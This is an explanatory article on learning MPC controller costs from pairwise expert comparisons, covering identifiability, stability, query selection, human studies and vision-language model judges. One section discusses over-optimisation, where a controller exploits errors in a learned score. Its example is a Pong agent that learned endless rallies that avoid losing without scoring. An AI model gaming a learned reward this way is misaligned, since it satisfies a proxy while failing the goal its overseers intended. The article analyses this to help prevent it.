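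Different weights can also produce exactly the same controller. *Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems* (Jin, Li and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) studies when an MPC controller's cost can be recovered from the inputs it applies. With linear dynamics, a quadratic cost and no constraints, as the paper assumes, the controller follows a rule u = −Kx, where K has one entry for each pair of input and state variable. For the three objects on springs, K has 12 entries, while Q and R have 24, or 23 once we fix their common scale. Watching the controller reveals at most K, so at least 11 of those 23 stay free however long we watch.

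This ambiguity is harmless as long as the system and the horizon stay the same. Jin and colleagues prove that all costs reproducing the observed inputs also give the same input in any weighted sum of the observed states. Six observations in suitably different states therefore determine the whole rule for the three objects, and further observations add nothing.

A change of horizon can make the ambiguity harmful. In a simulation with two state variables and one input, Jin and colleagues observed eight steps of a controller that planned ten steps ahead. They knew R but not the three independent entries of Q, and K had only two entries, so they could not recover Q exactly. They used their inferred Q to predict the controller's inputs at 1,000 new states with shorter horizons. The average error was 0.16 for a four-step horizon and 0.38 for a two-step horizon. Reusing the ten-step controller's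 rule gave errors of 0.70 and 1.86. So when the horizon changes, predictions from an imperfect estimate of Q can still be much more accurate than those from a copied rule.

### Watching good control and comparing runs

If we know that an expert controls the tank optimally with a three-step horizon, one observation is enough to determine q/r. For example, an expert who removes 73% of the level must have a q/r of 2. The two comparisons only gave a range for q/r.

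Unlike optimal behaviour, however, comparisons provide information about inferior runs. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that, except in a trivial system with one state and two inputs, there are always two rewards that lead to the same optimal behaviour but rank the other controllers differently. For example, a driver who always brakes in time gives no evidence about whether a scraped door is better than a broken axle. That ranking matters if a new constraint rules out the best plan and the controller has to choose among the rest.

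Skalse and Abate also show that a reward inferred from behaviour in one system can be completely wrong in another, even if the dynamics differ only slightly. The result applies when the reward may depend on the next state as well as the present state and input, because the observations then contain no information about the reward for next states that the old dynamics never produced.

Comparisons have the same limitation in a deterministic system. With the old pump, the change in the tank's level always equals the input u, so a penalty on the squared input and a penalty on the squared change in level give every run the same score. The scores differ once an engineer installs a pump twice as strong. With weights of 1 and a long horizon, MPC then removes 83% of the deviation at each step with the input penalty, but only 62% with the penalty on the change in level. The engineer can rule out the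 penalty on the change in level by choosing a score that depends only on each step's state and input, but this assumes the expert judges runs that way, which the engineer can't test with the old labels.

### A plan is not a run

Suppose the expert wants the tank to go from a level of 3 to 0 in three steps, with the smallest possible peak input. The best plan is −1, −1, −1. MPC applies the first input, reaches a level of 2 and plans again, once more with three steps available. The best plan is now −0.67 three times. The levels in the run are

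3, 2, 1.33, 0.89, …

Each step removes a third of what is left, so the tank never fully empties. Every plan is the best possible by the expert's rule, but the run misses the deadline.

The run misses its deadline because every new plan moves the deadline back by one step. The peak rule can't be written as a sum over steps, but that isn't the cause, because minimising the sum of the squared inputs gives the same plans and so the same run. If the horizon shrank from three steps to two and then one, the levels would be 3, 2, 1, 0 as planned. However, many controllers have no last step to count down to. Replanning can also help, as it did for the two-step controller in the first section.

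A score that ranks runs correctly is therefore not always the best cost for making plans. Confusing the two can also spoil the learning. Jin and colleagues fitted a cost to their eight observations as if they were a single plan, and no cost reproduced them exactly. The tank example shows why. With weights of 1 and a three-step horizon, a controller that starts at a level of 1 applies inputs of −0.6, −0.24 and −0.096. No three-step plan has these inputs, because its last input would be zero.

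With clean data, the confusion roughly doubled the prediction errors, to 0.33 for a four-step horizon and 0.79 for a two-step horizon. It mattered less when the researchers added 5% noise to the recorded inputs. The errors were then 0.18 and 0.34, compared with 0.14 and 0.35 for the correct method.

### Scores that depend on the past

When a score isn't a sum over steps, a run can depart from its plan even with a fixed deadline. Suppose the tank starts at 3 and has two steps. The score is the sum of the levels after each step plus twice the size of the largest input. The best plan is −1.5, −1.5, which scores 1.5 + 0 + 3 = 4.5.

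After the first input, the level is 1.5 and one step remains. If the controller minimises the score of that step alone, it switches the pump off, because an input of −1.5 would score 3 and no input scores 1.5. The whole run then scores 1.5 + 1.5 + 3 = 6, the same as if the pump had never been switched on.

Adding the largest input so far to the state, as in the previous section, solves the problem. A second input of −1.5 doesn't raise the peak, so the controller completes its plan. An additive score doesn't need this extra state, because the steps already taken add the same constant to every plan.

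A general trajectory score therefore has to cover both the recorded past and the plan to match the expert's judgement of the run. For a controller that never stops, the engineer must also decide how much of the past to include.

### When the search goes beyond the compared runs

A learned score is most reliable for trajectories like those in the data, but MPC minimises it over all trajectories the constraints allow. It therefore tends to choose plans whose scores are too low by mistake. Suppose 1,000 plans all have a true score of 10, and the fit adds an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 1 to each. The lowest learned score will be about 6.8, compared with about 8.5 if there were only ten plans. Searching more plans lowers the learned score of the chosen plan in this example without improving its true score.

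Errors in the learned score do more damage when the plans differ in quality, because a bad plan with a large error can score better than a good one with a small error. Researchers call it over-optimisation when the learned score keeps improving while the quality the expert cares about stops improving or gets worse.

Christiano and colleagues saw something like this in the video game Pong when they trained the reward without collecting new labels as the player improved. The player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless rallies.

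Recent results also show a large gap between learned and true rewards. Muslimani and colleagues fitted rewards to human judgements, trained controllers on those rewards, and evaluated the controllers with each task's own measure. For the first two tasks in the table, they converted people's ratings into thousands of comparisons per person. For the moon lander, one person compared 148 pairs.

| Task and measure | Task's own reward | Learned, cross-entropy loss | Learned, alternative loss |
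|---|---|---|---|
| Hopping robot, total reward | 2,540 | 991 | 1,011 |
| Reaching arm, total reward | −3.5 | −30.6 | −23.3 |
| Moon lander, landings on the pad | 100% | 50% | 70% |

These gaps can't all be attributed to over-optimisation, because the people who rated the robots may have wanted something other than the task's own reward, and some of the fits may have been poor. Separating these explanations would require tracking both the learned reward and people's opinion of the controller during training. If the learned reward kept rising while people began to prefer earlier versions of the controller, that would be strong evidence of over-optimisation.

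One remedy is to record a wider variety of runs, including bad ones. If no recording contains an input above 1, a flexible score can take almost any value for an input of 2. A few rejected runs with large inputs would correct this.

Comparing the learned controller's own runs is more targeted, because it tests the plans the search selects. El Hasnaouy and colleagues do this by pairing the current controller's runs with those of other controllers. They warn that the method lacks an exploration term and can get stuck. If the current controller beats all the others, the answers will keep favouring it, even if there is a better style of control that none of them uses.

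Engineers can also restrict the family of scores. In a quadratic score, the penalty on an input of 2 is always four times the penalty on an input of 1, so the fit can't penalise a large input less than a small one. But a quadratic can't represent every preference, as the settling-time rule showed. For a first test on a real machine, a restricted score and input limits close to the recorded range seem the safer choice, since a clumsy controller does less harm than one that exploits errors in a flexible score.

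### What stability requires

A closed loop is stable if small deviations from the target stay small, and engineers usually also want them to die out. Even a convex score that is zero only at the target doesn't guarantee this. Suppose the deviation doubles at each step unless the controller acts:

x(t+1) = 2x(t) + u(t)

Even with the same score, x² + u² per step, the result of MPC depends on its horizon. With a one-step horizon the controller does nothing, so the deviation doubles at each step. With a two-step horizon the deviation stays the same, and with a three-step horizon it halves.

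A terminal condition can provide the missing guarantee. In its simplest form, every plan must end at the target. With a two-step horizon, the deviation in the example then shrinks to a third at each step instead of staying the same. The general argument goes as follows:

1. Let J be the cost of the best plan from the present state.
2. After the first step, the controller can still follow the rest of that plan and then stay at the target, where the cost is zero.
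3. This costs J minus the cost of the step just taken, and the new best plan can't cost more.
4. J therefore falls at each step by at least the cost of that step. Since J can't fall below zero, the step costs must shrink towards zero.
5. If only the target has zero cost, the state must approach the target.

The last step of the argument requires a positive definite score, meaning one that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. Otherwise the system could stay away from the target with a score of zero. Convexity only makes the best plan easier to find. The argument also assumes that the score is additive, meaning that it is a sum over steps. Removing the first step from the plan −1, −1, −1 doesn't lower its peak input, so this proof doesn't cover the peak rule, although the level approaches 0 in that example.

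A terminal condition can be impossible to meet. If the input in the doubling example can't exceed 1, no two-step plan gets from 0.9 to 0, but a four-step plan does. Engineers therefore often require only that the plan end in a small region around the target, where a simple controller is known to work. They also add a cost for the last state, at least as large as the cost this controller would incur from there.

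El Hasnaouy and colleagues learn the last-state cost from comparisons, so it may be too small to ensure that the system settles. In the doubling example with a one-step horizon, a last-state cost of 2x² shrinks the deviation to two thirds of its size at each step, while 0.5x² lets it grow by a third. Such errors matter less with a long horizon. El Hasnaouy and colleagues use no terminal condition, and Krupa and colleagues include one in their general method but not in their tests. Most of the simulated systems settled anyway, but neither study's method guarantees it.

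A controller with a stability guarantee can also produce runs the expert dislikes. With a one-step horizon and a requirement to end at the target, the controller must remove the whole deviation in that one step, whatever weights it has learned. An expert who wants gentle control would need a longer horizon or a looser terminal condition.

### When the model is wrong

MPC requires the present state and a prediction of how it will change. If sensors reveal the state only partly, a program has to estimate it using a model, and errors in these estimates affect the learned score. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) analyses a system with a finite number of hidden states. After each input and measurement, the program updates its belief, the probability it assigns to each state. It then fits a per-step reward to the expert's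 comparisons, using these beliefs in place of the true states.

Let ε be the typical error in the beliefs, averaged over a run. Zolnouri and Cayci's upper bound on the error in the learned reward has two main parts. One comes from limited data and shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. The other comes from the inaccurate model and is roughly proportional to √ε. Collecting four times as many comparisons halves the first part but doesn't change the second, since halving that requires cutting ε to a quarter. Once n is well above some constant multiple of 1/ε, improving the model is therefore likely to help more than collecting more comparisons.

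This is an upper limit, so the actual error may be smaller. The limit holds only if the system is random enough for mistaken beliefs to fade with time. Deterministic dynamics that keep different states apart don't meet this condition, so the limit doesn't apply to the tank or the three objects on springs. The analysis also covers only fixed recordings, so it leaves out cases where a wrong belief makes the controller choose a different input, which leads to a different state and perhaps a worse belief.

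A wrong model can ruin the control even if the score is perfect and the state is known exactly. With q/r = 2 and a three-step horizon, MPC tries to remove 73% of the tank's deviation at each step. If the real pump is three times as strong as the model predicts, a deviation of 1 becomes −1.18 after one step and keeps growing in size. An expert would reject this run, but that label would change only the score, not the model. The fit might then put more weight on effort, which would make this controller less aggressive but make the score wrong for anyone who later corrected the model.

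## How many comparisons are needed, which ones, and who makes them

Correcting a wrong score takes more comparisons from the expert, and each one is slow because the expert has to study two recordings. A learned MPC objective can need hundreds of comparisons, but choosing the pairs well can reduce that number.

### Why random pairs waste answers

In the tank example, the expert's first two answers placed q/r between 1.62 and 3.18. Suppose the engineer has three-step recordings of ten controllers that remove 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the level at each step, all starting from a level of 1. The recordings form 45 pairs, two of which the expert has already judged. For 38 of the remaining 43, every q/r in the range implies the same answer, so only five pairs would narrow the range. An engineer who drew from the 43 at random would need about seven questions, on average, to reach one of these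 five.

Wilson and colleagues needed more than 500 random pairs to match the result of 50 chosen ones in a simulation of a car that has to rock its way out of a valley. Many different controller settings produced nearly the same motion, so the two trajectories in a random pair were hard to tell apart, and later pairs resembled earlier ones.

Even a perfectly chosen question can at best halve the set of plausible scores. The quadratic cost for the three objects on springs has 23 free ratios between its weights, so halving the range of each would take at least 23 error-free answers. If the expert is wrong 10% of the time, each answer gives at most 0.53 bits of information, and the minimum rises to 44 answers.

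### Choosing from a pool of recorded pairs

El Hasnaouy and colleagues propose two strategies. The pool-based one starts with recorded pairs that have no labels yet and calculates a value for each pair P = (T₁, T₂):

a(P) = U(P) · ( D(P) + d(T₁, T₂) )

The expert judges the pair with the highest value, and the program refits the score before choosing the next. The terms are:

- U(P) = 0.5 − |p̂ − 0.5| is the uncertainty, where p̂ is the fitted probability that the expert prefers T₁. It is 0.5 for an even prediction and 0 for a certain one.
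- d(T₁, T₂) is the distance within the pair, the sum of the squared differences between the two runs' states and inputs.
- D(P) is the distance from P to the nearest labelled pair. The program matches the runs of the two pairs in whichever order gives the smaller total, since it doesn't matter which run the expert sees first.

Without the distance within the pair, the program would favour near-twins. The tank shows how much the term matters. With q = 2.4 and r = 1, two of the five useful pairs have these values:

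| Pair | Uncertainty | Distance to nearest labelled pair | Distance within pair | Value without the last distance | Full value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% and 80% | 0.498 | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.013 | 0.026 |
| 50% and 100% | 0.480 | 0.028 | 0.656 | 0.014 | 0.329 |

Both pairs would split the range of q/r near its middle, at 2.28 and 2.15. But at the ends of the range, the scores in the second pair differ 4.5 to 6.3 times as much as those in the first, so a real expert would compare the second pair more reliably.

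Multiplying uncertainty by distance also has a statistical justification. In a logistic model whose score is a weighted sum of features, an answer gives information about the weights in proportion to p̂(1 − p̂) times the squared difference between the runs' features. The most informative question therefore compares runs with similar scores but different features, such as a fast run with large inputs and a slow run with small ones. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) also prioritizes near-ties, but between a language model's responses.

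### Generating new pairs

The second strategy, query synthesis, creates its pairs as it goes:

1. Choose the allowed starting state that is farthest from all those already used.
2. Run the current learned controller from this state.
3. Run a second controller from the same state, drawn at random from a list of the initial controllers and those learned in earlier rounds.
4. Ask the expert to compare the two runs, refit the score and add the new controller to the list.

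The starting states vary, but nothing makes the controllers produce new behaviour. Suppose the tank's list contains only controllers that remove up to 50% of the level, the learned controller removes 60%, and the expert would prefer 73%. The expert then never sees a run that removes more than 60%, and the answers only confirm the current score.

### Forty labels against three hundred

El Hasnaouy and colleagues tested both strategies on the three objects on springs, with labels from the settling-time rule. They began with ten MPC controllers with random weights and 20 labelled pairs, and each strategy then chose 20 more pairs, one at a time. For comparison, they fitted a score to the 20 initial pairs plus the whole pool of 280. The table shows results from 200 starting states:

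| Controller | Labels | Average settling time | Longest settling time | Preferred to the 300-label controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 300 | 8.86 | 17 | – |
| Pool-based | 40 | 8.48 | 13 | 101 of 200 |
| Query synthesis | 40 | 9.55 | 19 | 98 of 200 |

Both strategies therefore matched the larger dataset and did better than choosing the extra 20 pairs at random. Query synthesis was slower on average, but 61 of its 98 wins came from the tie-break, which favours the smaller peak force. When the settling times were equal, its average peak force was about 40% lower than the 300-label controller's.

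The pool-based controller settled faster with only a subset of the 300 labels, so a shortage of labels was probably not what limited the larger fit. The paper shows only one sequence of 20 questions per strategy, and a different set of initial pairs might have changed the order.

The count of 40 labels leaves out the choice between two fits in each round, which the program made using settling times from ten starting states. A real expert would need at least 20 more judgements to make these 20 choices, or 200 if they compared the two controllers separately from each state. The total is therefore between 60 and 240 judgements, which makes the saving much less certain.

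The pool-based strategy also reduces the number of answers needed, but not the number of experiments. Each of the 300 pairs had its own starting state, so the researchers simulated 600 runs before selecting any questions. On a real machine, it would be more efficient to run all ten controllers from each of six starting states, which gives 270 pairs from 60 runs.

### Doubt that an answer can resolve

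A prediction of 50% can mean either that plausible scores disagree about which run is better or that they all rate the two runs as equal. The answer helps to choose between scores only in the first case. A single fitted θ can't distinguish the two cases, but several other rules can, because they keep a probability distribution over many possible scores or controllers.

In Wilson and colleagues' query by disagreement, the program draws two controllers that are plausible given the answers so far and runs both from a random starting state. If the runs are too similar, it tries another state. The required difference is large enough that an expert whose desired behavior exactly matched one of the runs would choose that run about 95% of the time.

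Their second rule, expected belief change, evaluates many candidate pairs. For each pair, it calculates how much each answer would change the probabilities of the possible controllers, then averages the two changes, weighted by how likely each answer is. It did slightly better than query by disagreement on three of four tasks but took about ten times as long to compute.

Volume removal measures how much an answer lowers the total probability of the candidate scores before the program rescales it to 1. The rule chooses the pair with the largest guaranteed drop. However, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues proved in *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) that showing the same run twice is an optimal choice under this rule. Either answer then halves every probability, and rescaling restores them all, so the program learns nothing. The rule worked in practice because the search usually stopped at another pair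 before finding this optimum.

They recommend information gain instead:

gain = uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty if the score were known

Suppose two scores are equally likely to be correct. For pair A, each run has a 50% chance of being preferred under both scores. For pair B, the first run has a 95% chance of being preferred under one score and a 5% chance under the other. The answer has one bit of uncertainty in both cases. Knowing the correct score would leave one bit for A but only 0.29 for B, so the answers provide 0 and 0.71 bits of information about the score. Volume removal rates the two pairs equally.

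Information gain also provides a stopping rule. The engineer sets the minimum gain, in bits, that would justify asking each question, and stops when no remaining question meets its minimum. Bıyık and colleagues prove that this rule is optimal under their model of the expert, but the engineer still has to decide how many bits justify a minute of the expert's time.

### Precision where the controller needs it

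Learning the weights precisely can waste questions. For the three objects without constraints, at least 11 of the 23 ratios can vary without changing what the controller does, but a rule that reduces uncertainty about the weights may still ask about them. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, instead choose the question after which the plausible scores should agree most on something useful, such as how they rank the runs expected in use. Their method did up to 85% better than information gain at learning rewards that carried over to new settings.

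El Hasnaouy and colleagues also describe an older rule based on regret. Under this rule, the expert compares the best runs for two plausible scores, chosen so that each run does poorly under the other score. The rule is often impractical because it requires finding the best run for any given score. MPC already finds the best plan for a given score, so the rule seems well suited to learning an MPC objective, though they did not test it.

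*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar idea but also changes the environment. It draws many weights from the current distribution, keeps a varied subset and computes the best run for each. It then selects the pair of runs with the highest information gain. An outer search repeats this in imagined environments, with different objects on a table or different road surfaces, and keeps the environment whose best pair is most informative. For the tank, this could mean a different starting level or a tighter limit on the pump, which might reveal a difference between two scores that does not appear under the usual conditions.

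These searches can keep the expert waiting. In *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Bıyık and Sadigh (2018) report that choosing one question at a time took between 79 and 189 seconds per question. Choosing ten at once cut this to about 4 to 6 seconds each. The ten most uncertain pairs tend to be nearly identical to one another, so the paper's best method starts with the 200 most uncertain. It then repeatedly finds the two most similar pairs and drops the less informative one, until ten are left.

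Choosing pairs carefully does not always help. Wilson and colleagues found that 25 random pairs were enough to teach a simulated acrobat to swing up, so a better selection rule could have saved few comparisons. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compared an uncertainty-based rule with random choice for language models at equal budgets and found random choice hard to beat. A controller with few weights and a varied set of runs may not need a sophisticated rule either.

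### What a formula cannot test

The labels in both MPC studies came from formulas. This was reasonable for a first test, because a formula lets researchers check the result exactly and repeat the experiment freely. But a person, unlike a formula, may get tired by the fortieth question, miss a one-step difference in settling time on a small plot, or answer the same question differently the next day.

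People can also change their criteria as they see more runs. An expert may favor speed while every run is slow, then start to care about force once the runs are fast. Active learning makes this more likely, because later questions differ systematically from earlier ones. The program would then fit a single score to answers based on two different criteria.

Modeling a judge's mistakes as random errors covers only part of the problem. Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, describe a judge by two numbers, one for how consistently the judge follows their own standard and one for how close that standard is to the right one. Asking the same question repeatedly helps with inconsistency but not with a wrong standard.

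The best rule for selecting comparisons can also depend on whether the judge is simulated or human. In Tung and colleagues' navigation task, random runs in random environments were competitive when a formula gave the answers. People found such runs harder to compare, and the rewards learned from their answers were less accurate than those learned with CRED.

### What people do with selected questions

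The studies with people support choosing questions that are easy to answer. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues recruited 15 people for two simulated tasks and 12 for a real robot. Each answered 15 questions chosen by volume removal and 15 chosen by information gain, in random order and without knowing which method had chosen each one. Participants found the information-gain questions easier on all three tasks. On the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour learned from their answers to those questions.

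In a study by Tung and colleagues, 25 participants answered only six questions per task with each of three methods. With CRED, the median correlation between the learned reward and the intended one was 0.97 for a robot carrying coffee over a table and 0.78 for a delivery robot. The better of the other two methods reached 0.75 and 0.57 on the same tasks. Participants rated the ease of comparison at 6 out of 7 with CRED, and at 4.5 and 5 with the other methods.

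An expert may also need to know what to look for. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) had 12 people compare movements of a simulated robot arm carrying a mug. Telling them which feature the robot was uncertain about, such as distance from a laptop, improved the learned reward and reduced their workload. But one participant did not know how much priority to give that feature over the others. In some of the simulations, the learned reward improved at first and then got worse, because answers about one feature contain no information about how to balance it against the others.

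These three studies provide little evidence about shifting criteria, because the researchers helped fix the criteria in advance. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues had participants rank the features first, Merker and colleagues gave them four objectives, and Tung and colleagues told them what to avoid. This makes accuracy measurable but removes the reason for learning from comparisons, which is that the expert can't state the objective.

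Bıyık and Sadigh had ten people answer 150 questions per task according to their own preferences. About 70 answers were enough for sensible driving and about 100 for throwing a ball into a basket, although each score had only four features. One person preferred a collision to leaving the road. Others weren't sure how to judge throws that landed between two baskets, and the weights learned from their answers remained much more uncertain. These answer counts are a better guide to how many comparisons an expert would need to make than the 40 labels generated by a formula.

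### Vision-language models as judges

A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, can label pairs much more cheaply than an expert. In *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback Without Reward Modeling*, Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini a description of the task and three frames from each of the two robot clips in a pair. Gemini labelled 10,000 pairs in about ten hours. Controllers trained on these labels succeeded in 70% of attempts on average, compared with 78% for labels from a formula and 52% for imitation without labels.

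Judges trained or prompted for a particular field can agree well with people. In *RoboAlign-R1* (2026), a trained judge matched the human order on 87.6% of pairs drawn from 50 robot videos. In *VL-DPO* (2026), Xu, Jerfel and colleagues at the self-driving company Waymo had a model choose the best of 12 possible paths for a car. Training a driving model on these choices raised its score on separate human ratings by 12%.

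Other results show where such judges fail:

- Small models shown two images chose the second in at least 80% of their labels on four robot tasks, according to *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026).
- A judge's scores and its direct choices between pairs often disagree, as *TrustRoboReward* (2026) points out.
- Judging by the last frame alone loses information. In *Robometer* (2026), a judge trained on whole videos improved accuracy by 27% on pairs of different quality.
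- Accuracy generally rises with the visible difference between the two runs, as *PRIMT* (2025) found by comparing machine labels with those of human experts.

The last result is a problem for active learning, which selects close comparisons. A judge that is right on 87.6% of all pairs may be right much less often on the selected ones. Three frames also can't show whether a system settled in eight steps or nine. A model given the recorded numbers could calculate this, but it would still need information about how the expert weighs settling one step sooner against using a larger force.

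Most of these tests measure whether a robot did its task, and people largely agree on that. But tuning a controller often depends on personal preference or on knowledge of a particular machine. A vision-language model could sensibly discard obvious failures and leave the expert to judge the remaining runs. Replacing the expert entirely would first require evidence that the model's judgments match that expert's.

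### An experiment with real experts

A decisive test for MPC objectives would use a machine the participants know and a task for which they have no satisfactory formula. Forty engineers or operators could each train two controllers on separate days, one from random pairs and one from selected pairs, without knowing which was which. Each session would last an hour, including any time spent waiting for the program and any extra judgements needed to choose between fits.

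Both runs in a pair would start from the same state, as they do when *R2S-Eval* (2026) compares robot controllers. The screen would hide the controller's settings and show the runs in random order. Participants could also answer that they saw no clear difference, as the human raters in *ROOT* (2026) could. Half of the participants would see plots and half would see videos, to measure the effect of the display.

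The expert would see several pairs again during the session, with the sides swapped. Disagreement between the two answers would measure inconsistency, and a rise in disagreement towards the end would suggest fatigue. If the later answers shifted consistently towards gentler runs, for example, the expert's criteria would probably have changed.

A week later, the participants would compare new runs of the two controllers from ten new starting states, again without knowing which was which. Twenty people would provide 200 answers, enough to detect a 60% preference about four times out of five if the answers were independent. Because answers from the same person are not independent, the experiment would need more than twenty people.

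The same blind test should include a controller that each expert has tuned by hand for an hour, and one trained on a vision-language model's labels for the same selected pairs. If the controller trained on selected pairs did better than the one trained on random pairs but worse than the hand-tuned one, choosing pairs carefully would improve the method, but not yet enough to make it worth using.
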